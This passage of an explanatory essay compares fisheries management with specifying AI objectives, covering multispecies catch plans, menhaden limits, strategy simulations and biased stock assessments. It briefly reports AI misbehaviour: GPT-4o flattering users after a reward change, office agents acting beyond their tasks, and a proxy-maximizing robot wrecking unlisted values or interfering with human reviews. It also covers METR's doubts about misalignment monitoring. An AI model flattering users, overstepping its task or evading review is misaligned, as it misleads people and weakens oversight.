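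The ranking can change when one species eats the other. Catching the most prey then requires removing the predator, while catching the most predators requires leaving the prey unfished. Maximizing the total catch therefore benefits some fleets at the expense of others, and Farcas and Rossberg expect it to be the hardest of the three objectives to negotiate.

### A test on simulated food webs

Farcas and Rossberg tested these objectives on 37 computer-generated food webs. They built each web by adding species one at a time and removing those that died out, until arrivals and extinctions balanced. A typical web had about 2,000 species, of which 9 to 38 were fish.

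The simulated manager used a much simpler model, which extends Schaefer's equation to several fish species and leaves out everything else:

dB_i/dt = B_i(r_i − Σ G_ij B_j) − F_i B_i

G_ij measures how much each tonne of species j slows the growth of species i. Every 50 years the manager refitted the model to the current state of the web and calculated new targets. Each run lasted 1,600 years, and the researchers scored the last 400.

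They tested each objective with fishing rates that were fixed, adjusted to keep each stock at a target size, or made to rise and fall with the sizes of the stocks. In the table, the first figure is the catch as a percentage of the largest total catch that a computer search found for that food web, and the second is the percentage of fish species that survived.

| How the manager controls fishing | Nash Pressure | Nash State | Total Yield |
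|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fishing rates | 56.7 / 68.9 | 38.2 / 75.2 | 56.1 / 62.4 |
| Target stock sizes | 73.3 / 77.6 | 65.9 / 89.9 | 85.0 / 70.4 |
| Rates that follow stock sizes | 71.7 / 88.9 | 62.6 / 96.4 | 76.4 / 65.3 |

Single-species management, modeled on European Union practice, yielded 51.7% of the maximum and kept 62.7% of the fish species. Most of the multispecies plans did better on both measures, but a more complete objective did not guarantee a better result. An early fixed-rate version of the Total Yield plan, which lacked a safeguard that all the target-based plans in the table have, yielded only 33.9% of the maximum and kept 46.6% of the species.

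Even the fishing pattern that gave the theoretical maximum yield kept only 72.0% of the fish species, compared with 97.1% in unfished webs. The Total Yield objective includes every fish species in the web but values each only for its catch, so the best plan under it can still eliminate a species that eats or competes with more productive fish.

These results probably make all the plans look better than they would in practice, because the model assumed that the manager knew every stock's size exactly, the nets caught only what the crews aimed for, and there were no bad years. But a different kind of model supports the broad conclusion. In *Ecosystems say good management pays off*, Fulton, Punt and colleagues simulated a large fishery off southeastern Australia, including its ocean currents and the behavior of its crews. Multispecies and ecosystem management also outperformed single-species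 management there. Strategies that aimed for a high multispecies yield could raise the total catch without a notable decline in overall performance, although they produced a different mix of species.

### Why small errors had large effects

The simulated manager often lost a large part of the catch only because its model was too simple. Farcas and Rossberg attribute these losses to structural instability, meaning that small changes in the pressure on an ecosystem can cause large changes in its populations.

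For example, suppose two stocks compete so closely that each tonne of one slows the other's growth 90% as much as it slows its own stock's growth, instead of half as much. If fleets fish both at a rate of 0.40, each settles at 263 tonnes. If the rate on the first rises to 0.42 while the rate on the second stays at 0.40, the first settles at 132 tonnes and the second at 382. At 0.44, the first stock disappears. When the example stock lives alone, raising the rate from 0.40 to 0.42 lowers its biomass only from 500 tonnes to 475.

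A target for stock size is much safer, because a manager who sees the stock shrinking will cut the fishing rate. The rule that Farcas and Rossberg used was

F = F₀ + (1/T) × (1 − B_target/B)

where F₀ is the rate that would keep the stock at its present size and T, which they set at one year, controls how quickly the manager corrects a gap. If F₀ is 0.4 and the stock is at 450 tonnes against a target of 500, the rule lowers the rate to 0.29. If the result is negative, fishing stops. Target stock sizes gave higher catches and better survival than fixed rates under all three objectives.

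The target itself can still be wrong. The manager fitted the model to the ecosystem's present state, so its predictions were least reliable for states far from the present. The safeguard was to choose targets closer to current stock sizes than the model recommended and then recalculate them in the next cycle. For a single stock, with g as the effect of each tonne on its own growth, the adjusted target is

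B_target = (r + κB)/(2g + κ)

where κ sets the degree of caution. With r at 0.8 and g at 0.0008, the target is 500 tonnes if κ is zero. If the stock is now at 900 tonnes and κ is 0.0016, the target is 700, halfway between the two. The next cycle's target is 600, and the one after that is 550. With many species, the full version of the formula stays closest to the present for the combinations of species about which the model is least certain.

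Caution raised the catch under the Total Yield plan with target stock sizes from 57.0% to 85.0% of the maximum, and species survival from 46.3% to 70.4%. It improved survival in every plan but lowered the catch in one. Penalties that keep an AI system near a base policy have a similar rationale, since a learned proxy is usually most reliable for behavior similar to its training examples.

### A floor under every stock

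The 70.4% survival rate still meant losing almost a third of the fish species. Farcas and Rossberg then added a rule against deliberately reducing any fish species below 10% of its unfished biomass. If the calculation set a lower target for a species, the manager raised that target to 10% and recalculated the others.

The floor raised survival from 70.4% to 91.9%, while the catch went from 85.0% of the maximum to 85.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the floor, the plan had been losing about another fifth of the species for almost no gain in catch. Under Nash Pressure with target stock sizes, the floor raised survival from 77.6% to 87.0%, again with no significant change in catch.

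A floor stops the manager from giving up a scarce species for a slightly larger catch of a common one, but still allows trades above the floor.

The floor would have reduced the catch more if the species had been caught in the same nets. In the earlier bycatch example, keeping the slowest species at 10% of its unfished biomass requires cutting the fishing rate from 0.4 to 0.27, which lowers the target's catch from 200 tonnes a year to 179. The simulated floor also covered only the fish, which were about 1% of the species in each food web. Setting a floor for a species requires knowing that it exists and roughly how abundant it was before fishing.

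### Atlantic menhaden

Managers on the US East Coast have set a catch limit for Atlantic menhaden that accounts for a predator's needs. Menhaden are small, oily fish that striped bass, ospreys and whales eat. They also support the largest fishery by weight on that coast, and most of the catch goes to a single plant in Virginia that makes fishmeal and fish oil. The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission (ASMFC), through which the states jointly manage the fishery, had been interested in accounting for predators since 1999, according to *Balancing Model Complexity, Data Requirements, and Management Objectives* (2021).

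Its scientists compared several models before settling on one of intermediate complexity. ASMFC's *Ecological Reference Point Benchmark Stock Assessment* (2019) identified four key predators (striped bass, bluefish, weakfish and spiny dogfish) and included herring as their main alternative prey. Striped bass turned out to be the most sensitive to menhaden fishing, so the commission built its new reference points around them. ASMFC's *Atlantic Menhaden* defines two:

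- The target is the highest fishing rate on menhaden that keeps striped bass at their own target biomass, provided that fleets fish the bass at their target rate.
- The threshold is the highest rate that keeps striped bass at a lower biomass, the minimum that managers consider acceptable, under the same condition.

The objective is still to catch as many menhaden as possible, but with a constraint to protect the bass. The commission adopted this approach in 2020 and cut the next catch limit by 10% (Saving Seafood, 2020). The table combines the limits listed in *Atlantic Menhaden Stock Status, Research Planning* (Latour, 2025) with the commission's latest decisions.

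| Years | Catch limit (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | 216,000 |
| 2021–2022 | 194,400 |
| 2023–2025 | 233,550 |
| 2026 | 186,840 |
| 2027 | 170,000 |
| 2028 | 155,000 |

Within three years of the switch, the catch limit was higher than it had been before. In 2025, scientists lowered their estimate of natural mortality, the rate at which menhaden die from causes other than fishing. When the assumed rate is high, the stock must be very large to account for the catches and survey trends, because many fish die without being caught. The lower rate therefore implied a smaller stock. National Fisherman's *Fishermen push back on proposed 55 percent cut to menhaden quota* reports that estimated average biomass fell by 37% and the target fishing rate fell from 0.19 to 0.15.

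By the new estimates, the fishing rate in 2023 was 69% above the target but 44% below the threshold. ASMFC attributed the need for a cut mainly to the revised mortality estimate and secondarily to changes in the ecosystem model. The managers' objective was more complete than almost any other fishery's, but an error about the target species itself still led them to set the limit too high to meet it.

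The commission's menhaden board then chose not to meet the target. In October 2025 it cut the 2026 catch limit by 20%. Its scientists projected that, with this cut, the fishing rate had no chance of exceeding the threshold but a 100% chance of staying above the target. Lowering that 100% chance would have required a cut of at least 50%, and the board worried about the economic effects of cutting that much in one year.

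In the board's defense, ASMFC's *Atlantic Menhaden FAQ* (2025) says that, according to the ecosystem models, fishing between the target and the threshold will not cause striped bass to become overfished. An industry coalition also objected to claims that scientists had recommended cutting the catch limit by half. According to National Fisherman's *Scientists did not recommend a 54 percent cut to the menhaden TAC*, the scientists had projected the risk at different catch limits without preferring one. The model could estimate how each limit would affect the bass, but the board had to decide how much risk to accept.

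In November 2026 the board again chose moderate cuts, of 9% for 2027 and 17% for 2028, both from the 2026 limit. *Interstate fisheries commission approves menhaden quota reduction* (Harrington, 2026) reports that the original proposal was a 39% cut. A campaign group said in a press release, carried in *ASMFC Cuts 2027 Menhaden Quota Just 9%* (On The Water, 2026), that even a 50% chance of meeting the target required a 40% cut. Crews landed only about 147,000 tonnes in 2025, so the new limits would not have reduced that year's catch.

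The objective also remains incomplete. The commission reasoned that enough food for the most sensitive predator should be enough for the others in its model. But a coastwide fishing rate doesn't determine how many menhaden remain near a particular osprey nest. Harrington reports sharp drops in the number of osprey chicks that survive to adulthood, though this doesn't establish that fishing is the cause. The board responded to concerns about the Chesapeake Bay, a nursery for menhaden and striped bass, by adding another term to cover what the first additions had missed. It tightened a separate cap on the fishmeal industry's catch there, from 51,000 tonnes to 37,123 in 2027 and 33,847 in 2028.

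### Balanced harvest

Some scientists prefer one rule for the whole food web to a growing list of special cases. Their proposal, balanced harvesting, is to fish every species and size in proportion to how much new biomass it produces. Supporters argue that this would raise total yields and preserve the relative abundance of species and sizes, though it would leave fewer fish overall. Critics reply that catching young fish would reduce yields, that many small species are worth little, and that the policy would harm other things people want from ecosystems.

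In *What unmanaged fishing patterns reveal about optimal management*, Burgess and Plank (2020) analyzed when such a pattern would arise and when it would be best. Crews who are free to choose will switch to the most profitable fish until switching no longer increases their profit. If all species are equally valuable and equally easy and cheap to catch, crews will fish the most abundant species most heavily until every species has the same biomass. The fishing rate on each species is then proportional to its surplus production, the growth available for harvest, and the result is close to balanced harvesting.

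However, a manager would rarely want equal biomass. Suppose two independent stocks both have a growth rate of 0.8, but their unfished biomasses are 3,000 and 1,000 tonnes. Fishing each at its own F_MSY yields 600 tonnes a year from the larger stock and 200 from the smaller. Balanced harvesting in this sense yields at most 600 tonnes a year in total. One way to reach that total is to leave 750 tonnes of each stock, which overfishes the larger and underfishes the smaller.

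Burgess and Plank conclude that balanced harvesting is unlikely to be exactly optimal in any fishery. It may come closest to optimal where it already emerges without management, as in parts of Asia where people buy many kinds and sizes of fish. In Europe or North America, where prices differ more, it would require crews to catch many fish that sell for little.

### An index for the whole ecosystem

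Another approach is to measure the ecosystem's condition directly. Fulton and Sainsbury (2025) combine three kinds of information in *The ecosystem traits index is proposed as a composite index*.

The first indicator is how important each species is to the food web. It ranks species by their number of feeding links, by the number of predators that eat them, and by PageRank, a measure of how much of the web's energy flows through them. Each species keeps the best of its three ranks, and those in the top 5% count as hubs. The second indicator is whether fishing takes more of a species than its natural production can support, judged against the pattern of deaths in an unfished ecosystem. The third is resilience, which depends on the number of feeding links and how much they vary in strength.

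Each species gets a score, κ, for its abundance and the fishing pressure on it. The index averages these scores within each class of species, weights the classes so that hubs count for more, and multiplies the result by a resilience score R:

ETI = R × Σ_j W_j × (Σ_i κ_i N_ij / N_j)

Here W_j is the weight of class j, N_j is the number of species in it, and N_ij is the number of those species with score κ_i. R is 1.0 for a resilient ecosystem, 0.8 for a partly resilient one and 0.5 for one that is not resilient.

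Fulton and Sainsbury acknowledge that the values of R are somewhat arbitrary. They tuned the values so that the final ratings matched how simulated ecosystems responded, and they suggest 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25 as a more cautious set. A partly resilient ecosystem with a weighted average of 0.9 has an index of 0.72 with the tuned values and 0.45 with the more cautious ones.

Australia's fire danger ratings inspired the index, and using it as a warning signal is sensible. Maximizing it would be riskier because, like the seabed averages, it can hide the loss of a species, and a good score for the hubs can offset that loss. This is a reason to keep separate floors for individual species.

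People also disagree about what an index should contain. *Development and analyses of stakeholder driven conceptual models* (Seara, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes 29 workshops in the US Caribbean, where 236 people in seven groups, including fishers, managers and environmental organizations, drew diagrams of how their fisheries work. No link between two parts of the system appeared in all seven groups' diagrams. The most widely shared links, such as runoff harming coral reefs, appeared in five.

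### How often ecosystem information is used

Menhaden are unusual because managers rarely use information about the ecosystem when setting catches. In 2016 Mette Skern-Mauritzen and colleagues reviewed more than 1,200 marine fish stocks worldwide and found only 24 for which managers did so. In 2019 Kristin Marshall and colleagues reported more progress in a review of over 200 US stock assessments. The assessments included habitat or climate about twice as often as predation, but many mentioned these factors only as background and left them out of the calculations.

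Both counts are somewhat old. The reviewers looked for ecosystem influences on the stock being assessed, so the counts mostly don't measure how complete the objective is. An assessment that includes how many herring the cod eat may give a better estimate of the herring's MSY, but the target can still be the herring catch alone.

### Longer objectives and written principles for AI

AI developers also add terms to their objectives. In the earlier website example, a system that maximized only revenue and engagement quality drove diversity and community well-being to zero and ended with a utility of 14.1. If the designers add a floor of 3 for each omitted attribute, utility ends at 18.8, close to the best possible 20. If they think of diversity but not well-being, utility ends at 16.5 and well-being still falls to zero.

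Meta used something like a floor in 2023 when it trained its Llama 2 chat models. It built one model to score answers for helpfulness and another for safety. Training rewarded the helpfulness score unless the user's request was risky or the safety score fell below 0.15, in which case it rewarded the safety score instead. At that threshold, the safety model caught only 55% of the unsafe answers in Meta's test. A biomass floor would be similarly weak if surveys missed almost half of the depleted stocks. Developers now rely more on written principles.

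A principle such as "be honest" covers many situations its writers never imagined, while a list of forbidden outcomes might have to be very long, as the information bound discussed earlier suggests. In October 2026, OpenAI moved further toward principles by reorganizing its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It dropped much of its detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. It also kept some firm boundaries, which work like floors.

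Writing values down doesn't settle every trade-off between them. OpenAI makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, which helps when values conflict, but no short document can specify how much harm justifies departing from a user's wishes in every case. The menhaden board had a far more precise objective, with numerical targets, and still had to decide how much fishing income to give up for striped bass. An AI model has to make similar choices as it works, often without a public meeting or a vote.

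A principle also helps only if training makes the model follow it in unfamiliar situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several kinds of training on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. Training on cases like those in one test improved scores on that test but did not improve results in separate audits. Similarly, adding one species to a fishery's objective protects that species but may not protect others.

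Other training carried over better. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. OpenAI is exploring similar training to teach its models why their principles matter.

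These results suggest that better generalization would do more than a longer list to protect what nobody has listed, but the evidence is still limited. The experiments used older models, and tests on fictional dilemmas may be a poor guide to how an agent behaves after working for days on a real computer system. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

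Longer lists still work better for harms that developers already know about. In the simulated fisheries, a single rule saved about a fifth of the fish species with almost no downside. Likewise, a developer who knows that an agent should never delete a customer's backups gains little by hoping the agent will infer this from a general value. But a list can't cover unknown cases, and a developer can't confirm that a principle covers them by testing the model on its training examples.

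The menhaden managers also relied on a kind of generalization when they assumed that protecting striped bass would protect other predators. Biologists can check this assumption by counting bluefish and ospreys. Developers can likewise test a model in situations they kept out of its training, as the separate audits did. An audit can still miss harms its designers didn't think to look for, just as a survey that records only bass, bluefish and weakfish would miss a decline in ospreys.

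## Testing rules by simulation and revising them

The faults in a rule for setting catches can take decades to appear, and by then the damage may be hard to undo. Scientists therefore test rules on simulated fisheries before managers adopt them, and managers revise the rules as evidence comes in.

### A simulated manager

Management strategy evaluation tests a rule on a computer model with two parts. One part stands in for the real sea, and contains the fish, the fleet and as much of the ecosystem as its builders choose to include. The other stands in for the manager, who knows the sea only through imperfect surveys. Each simulated year has five steps:

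1. The program adds random error to the true biomass to produce a survey result.
2. A simulated stock assessment estimates the state of the stock from the surveys and catches so far.
3. The harvest control rule turns that estimate into a catch limit.
4. The simulated fleet goes fishing, and may exceed the limit or discard fish.
5. The surviving fish grow and breed, and the next year begins.

Researchers simulate decades of fishing under each rule, repeat the simulation with different random errors, and score the rule on several goals, such as total catch, steady catches and a low risk of collapse.

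The table shows the example stock over three years under the harvest control rule from the first section, which cuts the fishing rate below 0.4 when the estimate is under 500 tonnes. To keep the example short, the manager assumes the survey is accurate. The last column shows the slowest-growing species from the bycatch example.

| Start of year | True biomass of target (tonnes) | Survey estimate (tonnes) | Catch limit (tonnes) | Slow species (tonnes) |
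|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 600 | 240 | 500 |
| 2 | 460 | 414 | 137 | 335 |
| 3 | 522 | 522 | 209 | 302 |
| 4 | 513 | | | 244 |

The target species stays near 500 tonnes even though the survey is 20% too high in the first year and 10% too low in the second, so the rule scores well on that species. However, the slow species loses half its biomass. A simulation can reveal this kind of side effect before the rule is used in a real fishery, but only if it includes the affected species and someone evaluates how the rule affects it.

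### Four strategies for one fishery

Fulton, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *An Integrated Approach Is Needed for Ecosystem Based Fisheries Management*, applied the method to a whole ecosystem. The fishery they studied off southeastern Australia targets more than 30 species and catches hundreds of others by accident. By the early 2000s, it had several overfished stocks, and parts of the fleet were doing badly. A committee of managers, industry representatives and conservation groups helped design the strategies to be tested.

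The researchers ran each strategy for 20 to 40 simulated years in Atlantis, a model of the food web, seabed habitats and boats. The simulated crews decide where to fish, and they leave the fishery if they can't cover their debts. The table shows four of the strategies.

| Strategy | Main measures | Value of catch ($ million) | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 rules | Quotas for 17 species, based on catch trends | 95 | Nearly every target group fell by 35–65% |
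| More quotas | Quotas for 30 or more species, based on assessments | 95 | Seabirds and marine mammals increased, but discards stayed high and deepwater sharks fell by 30% |
| Integrated | Quotas, gear rules, extensive closed areas, and discards counted against quotas | 125 | Most threatened species recovered, and nearly all target species stabilized near their targets |
| Conservation | Quotas and gear rules, with over 80% of fishing grounds closed | 30 | The ecosystem recovered most, but the fishery lost money |

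Each kind of measure fell short when managers relied on it too heavily. Under the quota strategy, crews who had filled their quotas moved on to squid and other species with no effective limit, and threw back any fish they could no longer land. Closing most of the grounds protected the seabed but crowded the remaining boats together, and many of them spent most of the year tied up in port. The integrated strategy used closures for habitats and spawning grounds, which quotas can't protect, and quotas for the target stocks, which move in and out of closed areas.

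The conservation strategy also combined quotas, gear rules and closures, but it failed economically, so combining measures was not enough by itself. The integrated strategy did better because its designers matched each measure to a goal and spread the burden across the measures. They also designed it around the same goals that the researchers used to score the strategies, so it is not very surprising that it performed evenly across those goals.

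It also had costs. Between 18% and 65% of the boats left, depending on the type of fishing. A shortage of quota for spotted warehou kept boats from taking 60–75% of the potential catch of another species, ling. Australia later adopted a modified version, and Fulton and colleagues report marked improvements in the fishery. This is encouraging, but no comparable fishery kept the old rules, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new rules.

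The researchers warn against treating such results as forecasts. A model this detailed has too many uncertain parts to be used for setting a quota or choosing the boundary of a closed area, and is better suited to comparing broad strategies. The simulated crews are also worse than real ones at avoiding a particular species, so the model may overstate the loss of ling.

A simulation can also only compare the rules someone enters. The integrated strategy was so far from existing practice that participants first called it the "blue sky" strategy, and the committee needed encouragement to consider it.

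### Agents that search for rules

Reinforcement learning can get around this limit. An AI agent tries many actions in a simulation and adjusts its behavior to earn more reward. Researchers still have to choose the reward, but they don't have to propose each rule in advance.

Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues (2023), in *Pretty Darn Good Control*, trained agents on four simulated fisheries. The reward balanced long-term catch against a penalty if stocks fell below a threshold. In the simplest case, with one species, the agent rediscovered the rule recommended in theory, which is to catch everything above a fixed biomass. In the hardest case, boats fished two of three interacting species and one species' growth rate drifted over time. Under the best constant fishing rate, stocks crashed in a large share of the runs, because the extra catch made up for the penalty. The agent responded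 to the sizes of all three populations and earned more reward with fewer crashes. However, it was given the exact population sizes, which no real manager would have.

In that study, a large enough catch could outweigh the penalty for collapse. In Farcas and Rossberg's simulated food webs, a larger catch could not make up for falling below the floor.

A later study, *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2025), used a narrower reward. It modeled walleye, a freshwater fish that anglers catch in the lakes of Alberta, Canada. Walleye occasionally produce 10 to 30 times the usual number of young. The researchers used three rewards: total catch, a version that favored steady catches, and the catch of older, trophy-sized fish only. The table shows average rewards over 1,000 simulated years for total catch and for trophy-sized fish.

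| Rule | Total catch | Trophy fish only |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian government's default rule | 229 | 91 |
| Best constant fishing rate | 237 | 96 |
| Government-style rule with optimized settings | 253 | 89 |
| Agent that sees biomass | 250 | 93 |
| Agent that sees biomass and average weight | 249 | 127 |

For total catch, the agents did no better than a simple rule with well-chosen settings. For trophy fish, the agent that could see average weight earned about 30% more than any other rule. After a large generation hatched, it held back for roughly 8 to 15 years while those fish grew, and then took as much as three-quarters of the catchable fish in a year.

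All three rewards counted only fish that people caught, so a walleye left in the lake was worth only what it added to later catches. Better optimization found a better rule for this goal but did not make the goal more complete. Because the model contained no other species, the simulation could not have shown whether such bursts of fishing harmed the rest of the lake.

### Errors that lean one way

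The survey errors in the walleye study were random, and the estimates were too high as often as too low. Real stock assessments may tend to err in one direction, and a rule that works with unbiased errors can fail when there is such a bias.

*Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (Edgar, Bates and colleagues, 2024) looked for such a bias in 230 stocks, most of them well studied. It compared 756 old biomass estimates with the latest assessment's figures for the same stock and year. Relative to each stock's peak biomass, the old estimates were too high for 66% of stocks, and 11.5% too high on average. 8.5% of the old estimates were more than double the later ones.

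The overestimates were worst for the most depleted stocks. With 14 years of hindsight, estimates for collapsed stocks had fallen by half, while estimates for healthy stocks had risen by 23%. If today's assessments have the same bias, 24 of the 230 stocks have fallen below a tenth of their peak, instead of the 13 that the assessments show.

The error was also largest for the most recent year, which can create what Edgar and colleagues call a phantom recovery. Suppose the example stock has stayed at 200 tonnes for years, and each new assessment is accurate for past years but estimates the current year's stock at 300 tonnes. Managers see a recovery every time. The harvest control rule then allows a catch of 72 tonnes instead of 32, and the stock gains 56 tonnes that year instead of 96.

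Other fisheries scientists disputed the study. In news coverage excerpted by Saving Seafood, Steven Cadrin called its findings "invalid," partly because the newest assessments may be just as wrong as the old ones. Ray Hilborn said many fishery managers already look back at past estimates and correct for this kind of error. But *Taking stock of global fisheries* (Froese and Pauly, 2024) accepted that current models overestimate how productive stocks are and how well they are recovering.

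Cadrin is right that the study measures disagreement between assessments, since nobody knows the true biomass. But random disagreement should put older estimates above newer ones as often as below them, and newer assessments use more years of data on the same fish. The contrast between depleted and healthy stocks is less certain than the overall bias, because a stock whose latest estimate is too low by chance is more likely to count as depleted, and its older estimates will then look too high. Edgar and colleagues got similar results when they classified stocks by their condition five years earlier, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

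Managers can correct their estimates for a known bias. In *Data-rich but model-resistant*, Legault, Wiedenmann and colleagues (2023) simulated fisheries with biased assessments. Adjusting the latest estimate for past errors worked better than several simpler methods of setting catches, some of which led to frequent and severe overfishing.

### Learning from the wrong evidence

Managers could also expect to correct their mistakes through adaptive management, which means planning from the start to revise a policy as evidence arrives. They begin with several models of the fishery, act on them, compare each model's forecasts with what happens, and give more weight to the models that forecast well.

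*The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) shows that this can make matters worse. Suppose two managers each use a different Schaefer model of the example stock. Every year, each manager lets the stock grow and then catches everything above the biomass that is most productive according to their model. The first model has the right unfished biomass, 1,000 tonnes, but a growth rate of 0.4 instead of 0.8. The second has an unfished biomass of 600 tonnes and a growth rate of 1.12.

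| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Biomass the manager leaves in the sea (tonnes) | 500 | 300 |
| Growth the model predicts (tonnes a year) | 100 | 168 |
| Growth that occurs (tonnes a year) | 200 | 168 |
| Lasting catch (tonnes a year) | 200 | 168 |

The first model leads to the largest possible catch even though its forecasts are wrong by half every year, because it is right about the one thing the decision depends on. The second model's forecasts are perfect at the biomass its user maintains, so that manager sees no sign of a problem, despite catching less and leaving fewer fish in the sea than a manager using the first model.

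Boettiger's own simulations gave similar results. In one, a manager balanced catches of striped bass and herring against the number of cormorants, birds that also eat herring. Managing with the model that forecast better achieved only 38% of the best possible result, while using a model with poor forecasts came close to the best. In another, a manager began 99% sure of the model that led to good decisions, but after one round of learning switched almost entirely to the one that forecast better. Boettiger puts the loss from learning at 58% of the fishery's value with two candidate models and 32% with 42 candidate models.

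These examples prove that the trap exists, but they don't show how often real managers fall into it, because Boettiger chose the models to produce it. He expects the trap to be most likely when the candidate models are too few or too similar.

Managers can escape this problem by trying something that none of their trusted models recommends. If the second manager in the table let the stock rise to 500 tonnes, the model would predict growth of 93 tonnes a year, but the stock would grow by 200. The manager would give up 200 tonnes of catch while the stock rebuilt, then recover it in a little over six years by catching an extra 32 tonnes a year. Questioning the whole set of models in this way is called double-loop learning, while shifting weight among the existing models is called single-loop learning. Managers can also use a rule that needs no forecast, such as raising the catch slightly when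 the stock has grown and lowering it slightly when it has shrunk.

This learning doesn't necessarily make an objective more complete. To correct an omission, managers have to monitor things the objective leaves out and be willing to change the objective as well as the estimates.

### When regular correction guarantees improvement

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when revising an incomplete objective is certain to help. In one version of their model, the human reviews the state of the world at regular intervals of δ. At each review the human can keep the robot's proxy, replace it or switch the robot off.

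Regular review guarantees nothing if the robot can behave in any way that raises its proxy. In the website example, ad revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. A robot rewarded for revenue could raise it from 1 to 1.01 while unnecessarily cutting diversity from 7 to 0. A worse robot could do more damage for a smaller gain before the first review. By Proposition 3, the most the human can guarantee against the worst possible robot is a gain of zero, by switching it off immediately.

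Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the condition that the robot is efficient, meaning it causes no more change than its proxy score requires. A state is inefficient if the robot could have scored at least as well while changing at least one attribute less and none more. An efficient robot that raised revenue from 1 to 2 by reducing diversity would reduce it only from 7 to about 6.8.

Under Theorem 3, the human then includes the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources. The proxy is true utility with every other attribute fixed at its present value, as in Proposition 2.

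According to the theorem, there is a region around the present state s⁰ in which any efficient move that raises the proxy also raises true utility. This is because an efficient robot shifts resources only from attributes where they are worth less to attributes where they are worth more. For small moves, this gain outweighs the error from treating the sensitivities as constant.

Proposition 4 adds a limit on how fast the robot changes the world. If the rate stays below ε, the world can change by at most εδ in the time δ between reviews. As long as that change stays within the safe region, utility rises throughout the interval. The human then recalculates the sensitivities and chooses a new proxy.

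On the website, revenue and engagement quality have the highest sensitivity at first, so they go into the proxy. If the robot raises each by 1 between reviews, the human can stop it when all four attributes reach 5, where utility peaks at 20. If it raises each by 3, both are at 4 at the second review. Utility is then 19.7 and the proxy still looks right, but by the next review both have reached 7 and utility has fallen back to its starting value of 16.

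Commercial fishing is often slow enough for this guarantee but rarely efficient enough. Overfishing leaves fewer fish in the sea without raising the long-term catch, and trawls that lack escape grids drown turtles without increasing the shrimp catch. Selective gear brings a fishery closer to meeting the efficiency condition because it avoids harm that the catch doesn't require.

Besides efficiency and speed, the guarantee requires that the robot not interfere with the reviews. The human must also be able to see every attribute, including those outside the proxy, and judge which matters most at the moment.

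### Correcting AI systems

AI agents don't always meet the efficiency condition. In the office tests described earlier, some agents that had to reply to a customer also commented on an internal ticket, which didn't help complete the task.

Developers can sometimes correct a model quickly. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signals that had limited flattery. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

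The correction was fast because the flattery was obvious to ordinary users and OpenAI still had the old model. Before release, the company's standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, and it had no specific test for flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Restoring the old version couldn't undo any bad advice that people had already taken.

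Less visible harm may go uncorrected for much longer, even if a developer could act on it quickly. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

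METR did not find that Anthropic had missed a catastrophe, but its doubts concern Proposition 4's assumption that the human sees what has changed at each review. Fisheries managers have the same problem when they wrongly believe a stock has recovered, because they review the quota on schedule and still leave it too high. METR based its agreement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on safeguards or alignment training, so that agreement will become less reassuring as the models improve.

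## Many users of one shared system

The fishing rates that fleets impose on a species add up, so a limit that is safe for one fleet can fail when several fleets follow it. In the bycatch example, the slowest-growing species has r = 0.3. One fleet that imposes a fishing rate of 0.08 on it leaves 733 tonnes, almost three-quarters of its unfished biomass. Five such fleets impose a total rate of 0.4 and the species disappears, even though an inspector who assessed each fleet separately would approve all five.

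### The cost of holding back

Now let the same five fleets share the target stock, with r = 0.8 and K = 1,000 tonnes. Each fleet's lasting catch is its own fishing rate times the biomass that all five leave in the sea:

catch of fleet i = F_i × K(1 − F_total/r)

If all five fleets fish at a rate of 0.08, the total is 0.4, which is F_MSY. But if each fleet picks the rate that is best for itself given what the others do, they all fish at r/6, or 0.133. This is a Nash equilibrium, like those in the plans for interacting stocks, except that here the fleets share a single stock.

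| What the fleets do | Biomass (tonnes) | Catch of the fifth fleet (tonnes a year) | Catch of each other fleet (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five fish at 0.08 | 500 | 40 | 40 |
| Four fish at 0.08, the fifth at 0.24 | 300 | 72 | 24 |
| All five fish at 0.133 | 167 | 22 | 22 |
| Four fish at 0.133, the fifth at 0.08 | 233 | 19 | 31 |

The fifth fleet gains 32 tonnes a year by breaking the agreement shown in the first row. Once every fleet has broken it, a fleet that returns to 0.08 on its own raises the total catch from 111 to 143 tonnes, but its own catch falls and its rivals take all the gain.

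The slow species dies out in every row, including the first. Even fleets that cooperate perfectly over the stock they all want can destroy another stock that none of them takes into account.

### The Bering Sea cap

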